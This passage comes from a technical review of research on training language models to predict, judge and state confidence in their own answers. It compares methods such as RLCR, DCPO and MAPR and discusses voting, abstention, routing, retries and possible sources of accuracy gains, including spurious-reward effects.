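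Ma and colleagues avoid this with DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). The model writes a solution, a marker and a confidence score. The correctness reward applies only to the solution, and the confidence reward only to the confidence score. In the example above, the solution would get no update, while the confidence of 0.1 would still become more likely. PCL, like RLCR, applies one reward to everything the model writes, whereas MAPR puts its forecasts and solutions in separate rollouts.

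The target confidence in DCPO is halfway between the group's success rate and the answer's own mark, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two of eight attempts succeed, the target is 0.625 for the correct answers and 0.125 for the wrong ones. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. In this example, a model that can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones does best by always stating 0.125, although its real chance of success is 0.25. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

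DCPO still worked well in tests on Qwen3-8B. Averaged over the five benchmarks, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, compared with 0.248 for GRPO, and its accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 60.4%. Keeping the DCPO rewards but removing the separation of credit lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258, so sharing the credit did not trade accuracy for calibration.

Separating the rewards doesn't fully isolate the two skills, because the same weights produce the solution and the confidence. Even with separate rewards, basing the confidence target only on whether each individual answer was correct lowered accuracy to 58.7%. Ma and colleagues also saw unstable updates in this version, as in RLCR, and attribute them to the noise in single right-or-wrong marks.

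Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation. Starting from their finished RLVR model, they applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% instead of falling to zero, and ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that learning both skills together may help the model estimate confidence, although the RLVR model may also have been a poor starting point because its outputs had become less varied.

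DCPO is strong evidence that solving problems and assessing one's own performance are separate abilities. It gives the model the same kind of practice at solving as GRPO, and also trains the same weights on self-assessment. The model states its confidence after answering, so the stated number can't change the answer. Calibration improved greatly, while accuracy stayed within half a point. However, the confidence reward trains only the few words that state the number, which may be too little to affect how the model solves problems. A MAPR forecast, by contrast, contains thousands of tokens of reasoning about the problem.

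### Why estimates of RLCR's cost differ

Ma et al. and Wang et al. both trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR problems but reached different conclusions about which method is more accurate. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and ECE on each study's own mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | ECE, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, Wang and colleagues | ECE, Wang and colleagues |
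|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 60.4 | 0.248 | 64.2 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 | 65.3 | 0.145 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 | 64.7 | 0.122 |

RLCR's accuracy is 4.3 points below DCPO's in one study and 0.7 points above it in the other. Tan, Lin and colleagues found that their model's accuracy across ten groups of questions averaged about 0.9 points lower with RLCR's reward than with a reward for correctness alone. The largest loss was 2.1 points.

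Part of the gap in the first study comes from the prompt. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when it wasn't asked for its confidence. When Ma and colleagues did ask, the same model scored 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. It hadn't been trained with that prompt, so the request may have disrupted its answers. An unfamiliar prompt can't explain the gap between RLCR and DCPO, because both models were trained with a request for confidence.

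Small test sets explain some of the remaining difference. RLCR and DCPO tied at 90.2% on MATH-500, which has 500 questions. About three-fifths of the difference in the overall average comes from the two AIME competitions, which have only 30 questions each, and the loss there is about four questions. This pattern is also consistent with the weak incentive on hard problems.

However, chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, and RLCR scored below GRPO on all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH-500, the Llama model scored 28.8% with RLCR, 36.3% with GRPO and 36.5% with DCPO.

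The training settings also differed. Damani and colleagues used 32 rollouts per problem and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so a sensible confidence on a wrong answer had less influence on their updates. Ma and colleagues used eight rollouts and describe GRPO with the division. This could explain why those two studies disagree, but Wang and colleagues also describe the division and found no loss of accuracy. The loss evidently depends on implementation details that nobody has isolated.

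The 1.2-point gain over RLVR in Wang and colleagues' results isn't good evidence of transfer either. They also tested ReDoubt, which trains only the confidence of a finished RLVR model, and its accuracy was 1.4 points higher than RLVR's. ReDoubt's gain could have come from learning to judge answers, which might improve solutions through the shared weights, or from getting used to a prompt that asks for a confidence. On eight sets of general reasoning questions, ReDoubt scored 0.2 points below RLVR, and RLCR scored 0.1 points above RLVR.

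## Using self-predictions to choose, retry or decline

RLCR makes a model much better at judging its answers but leaves its accuracy about the same. This is what we would expect if self-prediction helps only when something acts on it. Giving a wrong answer a confidence of 20% doesn't correct it, but a program that reads the number can pick a different answer, ask for another attempt or hand the question to someone else, much as MAPR's gating uses forecasts to skip training problems. The results may improve a good deal even if the model is no better at the task. For each use, it matters whether the model solves problems it couldn't solve before or the program makes better use of answers the model could already produce.

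### Choosing among several answers

Suppose a model answers one question five times, giving A, A, A, B and B with confidences of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote picks A by three to two. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidences for each answer, giving 0.8 for A and 1.7 for B, so it picks B. Best-of-N selection, which here takes the single most confident answer, also picks B. If B is correct, both methods fix the plain vote's mistake. But they can only choose among answers the model has already written, so neither could have picked B if all five answers had been A.

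Weighted voting depends on calibration as well as discrimination. An overconfident model might compress the same five confidences into the top of the scale, giving 0.86, 0.84, 0.86, 0.98 and 0.96. Their order is unchanged, so best-of-N still picks B. But the totals become 2.56 for A and 1.94 for B, so the weighted vote switches back to A.

Damani and colleagues compared these methods on answers from the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. Averaged over seven datasets, confidence-weighted voting was more accurate than plain voting or taking the most confident answer. It also beat two methods that used the probability of the generated text instead of the stated confidence. All the answers came from the RLCR model, so the comparison doesn't show how much calibration training contributed. The training probably helped, because the matching RLVR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which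 is no better than chance, and weighting votes by it would improve little on plain voting.

The confidences in the example are also inconsistent. A and B can't both be correct, so their average confidences should add up to at most 1, but 0.27 and 0.85 add up to 1.12. Damani and colleagues found that the RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets, its totals often exceeded 1, though by less than the RLVR model's.

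Chen and colleagues used verdicts instead of confidences in a second version of their voting test. The 1.5B model also judged each of its 32 answers, and the final choice combined these verdicts with the vote count. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with a plain vote and then with the verdicts added.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on solving | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
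| AIME25 | 3.3 → 3.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.3 → 6.7 |
| MATH500 | 52.2 → 52.4 | 54.2 → 53.0 | 55.2 → 56.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4 → 22.3 | 23.4 → 23.6 | 25.8 → 27.2 |
| Minerva | 14.3 → 10.7 | 15.8 → 13.6 | 16.2 → 16.2 |

The verdicts raised the average of the model trained to give them by 1.5 points and lowered the averages of the other two models by 0.9 and 0.8 points. These effects are small. The gain is one question on AIME25 and six on MATH500. The verdicts also required another 32 outputs per question, which could have been used for 32 more votes.

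On MATH500, verdict training raised the plain vote's score by 3.0 points, and using the verdicts added another 1.2. This is evidence against the view that self-prediction training helps only when the predictions are used.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a general measure of how much a model can gain by selecting among its own answers. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of model $f$. The model scores each of its answers with $\hat u_f$, and a function $w$ turns the scores into weights. The generation-verification gap is the gain in accuracy from reweighting the answers:

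$$\text{gap}(f) = J\bigl(f[w(\hat u_f)]\bigr) - J(f).$$

In most of their tests, an answer gets a weight of 1 if its score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The gap is then the accuracy of the answers the model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If six of a model's ten answers to a question are correct, and four of the five it keeps are correct, the gap is 80% minus 60%, or 20 points. The relative gap is the gap divided by the room for improvement, which is 40 points here, so it equals 0.5.

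Song and colleagues found no positive correlation between gap and accuracy with any of their scoring methods. In the Qwen-2 family, one method gave a gap of 3.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 5.3 at 1.5 billion and 2.4 at 72 billion. This is partly because more accurate models have less room to improve. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. The relative gap accounts for the smaller room for improvement, and with some scoring methods it rose steadily with the amount of computing used in pre-training.

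The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the Qwen-2 models had gaps below one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Selection should help more with sudoku, since a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. On four-by-four puzzles, it raised the 72B model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps near zero, apparently because they couldn't do the reasoning needed to check a grid.

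A model can learn to give better single answers by training on the answers it selects. Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that passed the models' own checks, then repeated the process. Accuracy rose even when the models didn't check their answers at test time, though some of the first-round gain for the 7B and 14B models came from following the required answer format. The accuracy gap between the selected answers and all the model's answers shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. After training, the models were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, so they became more reliable but lost some correct answers that they had found only rarely. This isn't transfer as defined here, because the models were trained on selected solutions, not on judging them.

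Later results for self-verification are less encouraging. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports little gain from it on any task. Stronger models were less effective at checking their own answers but more effective at checking those of other model families. A likely reason is that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and training for reasoning can strengthen this bias. Song and colleagues tested models without such training, which may explain why they found a more favourable trend with model size. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which uses GPT-4o as a fixed checker in some tests, reports high gains when the model producing the answers is weak or of medium strength.

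The near-zero gap on trivia may not hold for all facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes experiments with invented facts, which let the researchers control a model's exposure to each one. They found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure. There is also some evidence of a gap in creative writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that the draft a model picks from several is better on average than a single draft.

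### Declining tasks

Declining tasks can reduce the number of wrong answers a model gives, but it can't increase the number of correct ones. Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 tasks, and it declines 30, of which it would have solved 6 and failed 24. It solves 54 of the 70 tasks it attempts, so its accuracy on attempted tasks is 77%. Its wrong answers fall from 40 to 16, and its correct answers fall from 60 to 54.

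Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a declined task scores 0, the model scores $60-40c$ by attempting everything and $54-16c$ by declining the 30 tasks. Declining is better when $c$ is above 0.25. In the contracting experiment by Barkan and colleagues, where a failure cost as much as a success earned, declining those tasks would have raised the profit on 100 tasks from $20 to $38. Declining 30 tasks at random would have left about 42 successes in 70 attempts, still 60%, so the rise to 77% depends entirely on discrimination.

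Ordinary RLVR effectively sets $c$ to zero. Damani and colleagues point out that it gives a wrong answer the same reward as a refusal to answer, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. They cite Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found with their AbstentionBench test that models struggle to decline when they should and that training for reasoning often makes this worse.

### Sending questions to a larger model

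A larger model can attempt the tasks that the smaller model declines. Suppose it solves 80% of the 30 declined tasks, or 24. With the smaller model's 54 correct answers, the total is 78 out of 100, close to the 80 that the larger model would solve if it attempted every task with the same success rate. The smaller model still handles 70 of the tasks. Sending 30 random tasks to the larger model instead would give a total of only about 66. The extra correct answers come from the larger model, since the smaller model still solves 54.

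*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make the forecasts this requires. Eleven models with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters answered questions from five datasets covering medicine, facts, mathematics, science coding and university exams. Llama 3.3 70B graded each answer as great, ok or bad. Before answering, each model predicted the grade it would receive.

Large models, especially those trained for reasoning, often predicted their own performance fairly well without help. Small models, which have the most to gain from passing questions on, typically did no better than guessing. To improve the predictions, Ashley and colleagues tried adding a report card to the prompt, which listed the model's most common grade on each dataset, and separately tried fine-tuning the model on past questions and grades. Fine-tuning raised prediction accuracy by 52 percentage points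 for a 1B Llama model, 24 for a 3B model and 7 for an 8B model, but lowered it by 2 points for the smallest model, MobileLLM 0.9B.

These gains may reflect less self-knowledge than they appear to. A model with a report card can predict well just by recognising a question as competition mathematics and repeating its usual grade for such questions. Fine-tuned models could do the same, and Ashley and colleagues note that these models' predictions were best for small models, whose grades varied least. A router using such predictions would send nearly all competition mathematics to the larger model, but a fixed rule could do that without any forecast. To improve on that rule, the forecasts would have to separate easy from hard questions within a dataset.

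Ashley and colleagues evaluate only the predictions and leave the test of a complete routing system to future work. They also say that fine-tuning requires either a second set of weights for the predictions or some loss of performance on the answers. For these models, routing would have to improve results enough to make up for any such loss.

### Matching effort to difficulty

A forecast could also determine how long a model works on a problem. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) pairs a large reasoning model with a smaller one, of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, that supervises it. The small model first restates the problem and rates it as easy, medium or hard. The rating determines which reasoning strategy the large model uses and how many steps it may take. As the large model works, the small one checks parts of the reasoning and inserts advice when it finds a mistake. When the steps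 run out, the program forces a final answer.

With the 1.5B supervisor, a 14B reasoning model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 84.0% to 85.7%, and its outputs became about a third shorter.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.9 | 691 | 94.5 | 2,903 |
| Without planning and difficulty rating | 95.7 | 983 | 94.2 | 3,307 |
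| Without checks during the work | 94.5 | 650 | 93.8 | 2,770 |
| Without the forced stop | 95.8 | 971 | 94.4 | 3,096 |

Planning added only 0.2 points of accuracy on GSM8K (about three questions) and 0.3 points on MATH500 (one or two questions). It mainly saved tokens, about 30% on GSM8K and 12% on MATH500. The large model did solve slightly more problems with outside help, but most of the additional correct answers came from the checks during the work. This is not strictly self-prediction, because the small model rates the problem without predicting whether the large one will solve it, and the large model makes no prediction.

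### Retrying after a bad verdict

A retry gives the model a fresh attempt, so it can solve a problem that it first got wrong. It can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 tasks right and retries every answer that it judges to be wrong. A retry fixes a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a correct one 30% of the time. If a share $r$ of the verdicts is wrong, for correct and incorrect answers alike, the expected change in the number of correct answers is

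$$40(1-r)(0.2) - 60r(0.3) = 8 - 26r .$$

With perfect verdicts, the model gains eight correct answers. With 40% of the verdicts wrong, it loses 2.4, and it breaks even when about 31% are wrong. A more accurate model has more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so it needs better verdicts to benefit.

Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, measured the effect of incorrect verdicts. They started with verdicts based on the correct answers and flipped a growing share of them at random. As the errors increased, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily with all three correction methods they compared.

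They also tested methods that have no access to the correct answers. Self-Refine has a model criticise and rewrite its answer, ProCo has it solve a question designed to check the answer, and ST-CoT prompts it to think more deeply when it seems uncertain. Their own method gives the model a memory of its past mistakes, with corrections written by a stronger model, GPT-5 mini. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, in per cent.

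| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt after a few worked examples | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| ProCo, three rounds | 60.6 | 57.4 |
| ST-CoT, three rounds | 61.0 | 63.7 |
| Single attempt with the memory | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| Memory, then a verdict and one retry if needed | 69.9 | 68.1 |

After three rounds, all the methods without the memory scored lower than a single attempt, and Self-Refine lost more than ten points. These models are old and fairly weak, and newer ones may judge their own answers well enough to benefit.

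The memory helped both models, but the verdict and retry helped only GPT-3.5. Llama did just as well with the memory and a single attempt, which suggests that its gain came from the stronger model's corrections. Better verdicts would have made the retries more useful. When Li, Wu and Boulet supplied perfect verdicts, the same method reached 76.9% with GPT-3.5 and 75.9% with Llama.

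## What in the training causes the gain

Some of the methods made models more accurate even without using a self-prediction. MAPR had the largest gain over GRPO, and VeriThinker had small gains over untrained models. Learning to predict or judge could have caused these gains by helping the model catch mistakes, teaching it to plan, strengthening internal features that solving also uses, or making the network simpler. But the same training often included more practice, more computing or help from a stronger model, which could also explain the gains, and some models improve under almost any reward.

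### Catching mistakes

A model that learns to judge finished answers may also notice errors while it is still working. Chen and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which most of the checks that reasoning models wrote into their solutions had little effect on the final answer, because the models couldn't judge their own work reliably. Verdict training might improve that judgment enough for the checks to catch errors and change the answer.

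If so, accuracy should rise most in the models whose judgment improves most. The three models that Chen and colleagues trained fit this pattern. From smallest to largest, their verdicts on another model's solutions improved by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, and their accuracy relative to solving practice changed by +1.5, +1.0 and −0.5 points. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and an experiment by Tan and colleagues goes against it. Confidence training raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.84, but its accuracy barely changed.

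The best direct evidence for this mechanism is that models trained to give verdicts recovered from planted mistakes. In VeriThinker, training on random labels did not shorten solutions, which also suggests that the model has to learn which solutions are correct. However, that result concerns length, so it is weak evidence about why accuracy rose.

### Planning before solving

A forecast comes before the attempt, so practice at forecasting could teach a model to assess a problem and choose a method before it starts. This would help explain why MAPR gained more than methods that train a model to make judgments after it answers. It also fits the finding that MAPR's predicted concepts no longer helped the model as hints.

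If planning is the cause, rewarding only the predicted concepts should keep most of the gain, and rewarding only the predicted pass rate should lose most of it. A MAPR model doesn't write a forecast before solving a test problem, so any planning has to happen within the solution and should change it. One could check whether its solutions settle on a workable method earlier than a GRPO model's do.

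Like the hints, a gain from planning wouldn't depend on self-knowledge.

### Features shared by solving and judging

The same network produces the solutions and the judgments, so training on judgments might strengthen features that solving also uses. The most relevant evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a study of Llama-3.1-8B presented at ICML in 2026. In the study's Explicit Confidence Task, the model stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with how uncertain it was between the answer options when it answered directly. In the Delegate Game, the model chose whether to answer a question or defer.

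Even before instruction tuning, the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance. Instruction tuning and further fine-tuning each improved the match. Training on the Delegate Game also improved the model's stated confidence, although the game's labels only marked whether to answer or delegate. After training, the researchers could recover more information about the model's uncertainty from its internal activity while it reported its confidence. In that activity, the direction that tracked reported confidence also aligned with the direction that tracked how certain the answer was.

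Answering and reporting therefore share some structure. But when the researchers altered the model's activity along the relevant directions, its confidence reports changed while its accuracy stayed largely the same. This is evidence that the training improved the model's reports rather than its ability to solve problems. The training seems to have connected the reports to uncertainty already present when the model answered. The confidence task also compares the reports with the model's own uncertainty, so a model that is sure of a wrong answer can score well by reporting high confidence.

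The interventions don't rule out transfer, because they only altered the activity of a finished model. Training the weights on both tasks for hundreds of steps could change the solutions as well.

### Simpler networks

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, propose that a network learning to predict itself will make itself simpler, because a simpler network is easier to predict. They tested this on small classifiers, which recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), identified objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) or judged whether a film review was positive (IMDB). Each network also had to predict some of its own activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce for a given input. If $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a$ the $n$ activations and $\hat a$ the network's predictions of them, training minimised

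$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 ,$$

where $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each task. Training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

The researchers measured complexity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, which is narrower when more weights are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which they interpret as the effective number of dimensions the trained model uses. They removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring so that all the networks had the same structure.

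Self-modelling reduced both measures on all three tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. Accuracy rose slightly on the film reviews but did not improve on the digits or the photographs. When self-modelling was given the most weight, the two smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task properly, and the researchers could not obtain meaningful RLCT values for them.

It is unclear whether self-modelling caused the simplification. A follow-up post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, addresses the worry that a network could predict a layer just by copying it. It reports that the weights moved towards a plain copy but did not reach one. A commenter raised a harder objection, that a network could always guess 0 while training shrinks its activations. An activation of 2 then adds 4 to the squared error, but an activation of 0.5 adds only 0.25, so the loss falls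 without the network learning anything about itself. The proper control is to penalise large activations directly, which the researchers agreed was a good idea and planned to test.

Another commenter suggested that the digit networks had more capacity than they needed, and that self-modelling helped by using up the excess. This would explain why the smallest networks broke down. It would also mean that networks working at the limit of their capacity gain less from self-modelling.

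The results don't transfer easily to language models that predict their own success. These classifiers predicted their own activations, not whether they would classify an image correctly. Training could also make those activations more predictable, whereas MAPR doesn't reward solutions for being predictable. RLCR's Brier term does, but a model can also make its results predictable by failing every time.

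### Hidden practice at solving

Some training on self-prediction may be practice at solving in disguise, as when a model judges a bare final answer by solving the problem again. Let $p$ be its chance of solving the problem correctly, and let $m$ be the chance that a wrong attempt gives the same answer as the wrong answer it is checking. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers to judge, the expected share of correct verdicts is

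$$p + \tfrac12(1-p)(1-m).$$

With $p=0.6$ and $m=0.25$, the model gets 75% of the verdicts right. If it gets better at solving and $p$ rises to 0.7, it gets about 81% right. The verdict reward always rises by at least half as much as $p$, so it indirectly rewards better solving.

MAPR's forecasts, which average 2,293 tokens, may also give the model practice at solving problems. But forecasts are less closely tied to solving than verdicts are, because a forecast isn't rewarded for getting the answer right.

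No experiment has isolated the effect of hidden practice, so this explanation is an inference from how the methods work. It fits the lack of a clear accuracy gain from DCPO, whose confidence reward covers only the few words that state the number. But it can't explain VeriThinker's results, because those models gained accuracy from training in which they replied only with a fixed sentence. Hidden practice could therefore explain much of the gain from judging bare answers, but not all gains from learning to judge.

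Researchers could test whether the gain comes mainly from the model practicing solutions while it writes verdicts and forecasts. They could limit these outputs to a few tokens, and if accuracy still rose, such practice could not be the main cause. They could also count how many outputs contain a fresh solution when length is not limited.

### More computing and outside help

Kim and colleagues compared MAPR with GRPO at equal training time, so extra computation alone doesn't explain MAPR's gain. Other comparisons are less even because verdict training produced twice as many outputs per step as solving practice, PCL used evaluations by GPT-4.1, and the Llama model with Tan and colleagues' critiques learned from a much larger model.

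The estimated gain usually shrinks as the comparison gets fairer, though MAPR is the main exception. PCL beats fine-tuning followed by GRPO by about 3.5 points, but its consistency reward accounts for only one or two of those points. In Tan and colleagues' work, critiques came with a gain of 4.7 points in a comparison of whole training systems, but 1.1 points in a closely matched experiment on Qwen3-4B.

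### Models that improve under almost any reward

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on DeepScaleR, the problem set that MAPR also used, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with other rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with every reward they tried.

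| What the reward depended on | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Match with a likely but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Answer placed in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues found that the gain from random rewards depends heavily on the model family, and they attribute much of it to habits the model acquired before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

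The researchers also tested this habit directly by making each untrained model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python. The table gives these models' MATH-500 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Answers with code | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when made to use Python | Effect of meaningless rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 36.2 | 60.4 | Gains, slower with random rewards |
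| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 41.6 | 22.2 | Gains from rewarding wrong answers |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 | Flat or worse |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 36.8 | 15.2 | Little change or worse |

Of these five models, Python helped only the two that already used it well. It also raised the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote code on its own, from 3.0% to 13.0%. Qwen2.5-7B, however, was better at mathematics without code, and about 94% of its gain in training came from problems on which it stopped using code.

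Random rewards encourage and discourage every kind of answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute their consistent effect to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one round of updates can change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping never restricts its increases, but it does restrict its decreases once the probability falls to 0.72. On balance, random updates therefore raise the probability of common words. Without clipping, the model did not improve reliably, and scores in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

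Others doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text. On a newer set of problems, it completed none. Some of its apparent gain from training came from learning to use a chat format that had initially lowered its score. When Wu and colleagues trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers gave steady gains.

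Later papers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, although the model could have learned to solve some of them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and its authors believe that their training problems do not overlap with Qwen's training data. In a critique of several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

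For self-prediction, this matters most when a study compares a trained Qwen model with an untrained one. It matters less for MAPR, because the GRPO model was also rewarded for correct answers and had the same chance to strengthen useful habits. But MAPR's forecasts add further updates, which might strengthen those habits more. Kim and colleagues found smaller gains on Llama and Gemma than on Qwen3, which would fit with part of MAPR's advantage coming from habits peculiar to Qwen.

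Memorised problems could also have affected the results of Chen and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of AIME problems, it could complete some from 2024 but none from 2025. The table gives accuracy after verdict training minus accuracy after solving practice, in points.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 3B | +1.1 | −1.8 |
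| 7B | +3.1 | −6.4 |

For all three models, verdict training compared more favorably with solving practice on the older competition than on the newer one. Verdict training may therefore have preserved remembered answers better than it taught new skills. This is weak evidence because each competition has only 30 questions. The AMC23 results suggest the opposite, because the 7B model could complete many of those problems from memory but scored lower after verdict training.

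### Learning from feedback on mistakes

Training with a verifier can improve a model's first attempts even without a reward for self-prediction. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model can often find the flaw in a plausible solution only when it also sees a correct one. They trained a verifier, based on Qwen3-8B, to give similar feedback without seeing the correct solution.

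They then used the verifier to train a second copy of Qwen3-8B, which had already stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. This copy wrote a solution, received a verdict and feedback, and revised the solution. Its reward depended only on whether its final solution was correct. The verifier did not change during this stage.

The model's first attempts improved, although it received no feedback before making them. On hard problems, which the original Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. Training with ordinary RLVR for the same number of additional steps gave no gain. However, each step with the verifier can include several solutions, so the two methods may not have used the same amount of compute.

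In another version, the model gave itself feedback without a reference solution. Its first-attempt accuracy on both groups of problems combined rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the trained verifier. Although the model judged its own work, the reward still depended on correct solutions.

These results support the idea that learning about mistakes can improve first attempts, but the useful part may be the feedback on what went wrong. A confidence of 20% or a verdict of "wrong" doesn't identify where the error is. In a separate test on hard problems, Wu and Raghunathan gave the model perfect verdicts. Adding written feedback from an untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 points, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

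The feedback loop may also help simply by turning some failed attempts into successes. In ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If some of the revised attempts succeed after feedback, the model can learn from that problem. This is also an inference, but it would explain why the model improved after ordinary training had stopped working.

### Random scores as a control

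In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) show how much a matched control can change the interpretation of a gain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without providing the correct answers, rewarding attempts that agreed with the model's most common answer. They then added a small reward based on how the model's uncertainty varied during a solution. Like a self-prediction reward, this one is derived from the model itself, but the model never estimates its own success.

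One control replaced the uncertainty score with a random number. A separate experiment on imitating correct solutions used the same solutions with and without weights based on the score. The table gives the real score's advantage over each control, in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Advantage | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, against no added score | 1.22 | −0.25 to 2.85 |
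| Reinforcement learning, against random scores | 1.23 | −0.06 to 2.54 |
| Preferences between correct solutions, against random preferences | 1.25 | −0.90 to 3.47 |
| Weighted imitation, against equal weights | 1.93 | 0.44 to 3.44 |

Only the interval for weighted imitation excludes zero. The 2.08-point advantage over no added score given in the abstract is the difference between the average scores in the main results. On a test of judging whether answers were correct, training with the uncertainty score beat training without it by 1.24 points, but training with random scores did exactly as well, so the improvement isn't evidence that the uncertainty score itself helped.

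Gwak and Ritter also explain how a tiny additional reward can have a large effect. Suppose four attempts all give the same answer and so earn the same main reward, but a small bonus makes their totals 1.03, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.97. GRPO divides each total's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about $+1.16$, $+0.39$, $-0.39$ and $-1.16$. Bonuses a tenth of the size would give almost the same advantages. A problem that would otherwise have produced no update therefore produces a full-sized one, whether or not the bonus contains useful information.

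The same thing can happen when RLCR or PCL adds a reward for self-assessment. A better control than random scores would be to calculate the real bonuses and then shuffle them among the attempts that agree with the most common answer. Gwak and Ritter point out that this keeps the size of the updates the same and removes only the link between each bonus and its attempt.

### The missing experiment

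A similar experiment could test whether learning to forecast causes MAPR's gain. Researchers would train four versions of each model on the same practice problems, with the same total computing. One version would use ordinary GRPO and spend the extra computing on more solutions. The other three would also make forecasts. One would be rewarded for matching its own pass rates, another for matching a different model's pass rates, and the third for matching its own pass rates shuffled between problems. The table shows the results expected under each explanation, compared with ordinary GRPO.

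| Explanation | Own pass rates | Another model's pass rates | Shuffled pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns about its own abilities | Gain | Smaller gain | No gain |
| Judging difficulty makes it plan or practise solving | Gain | Similar gain | Little or no gain |
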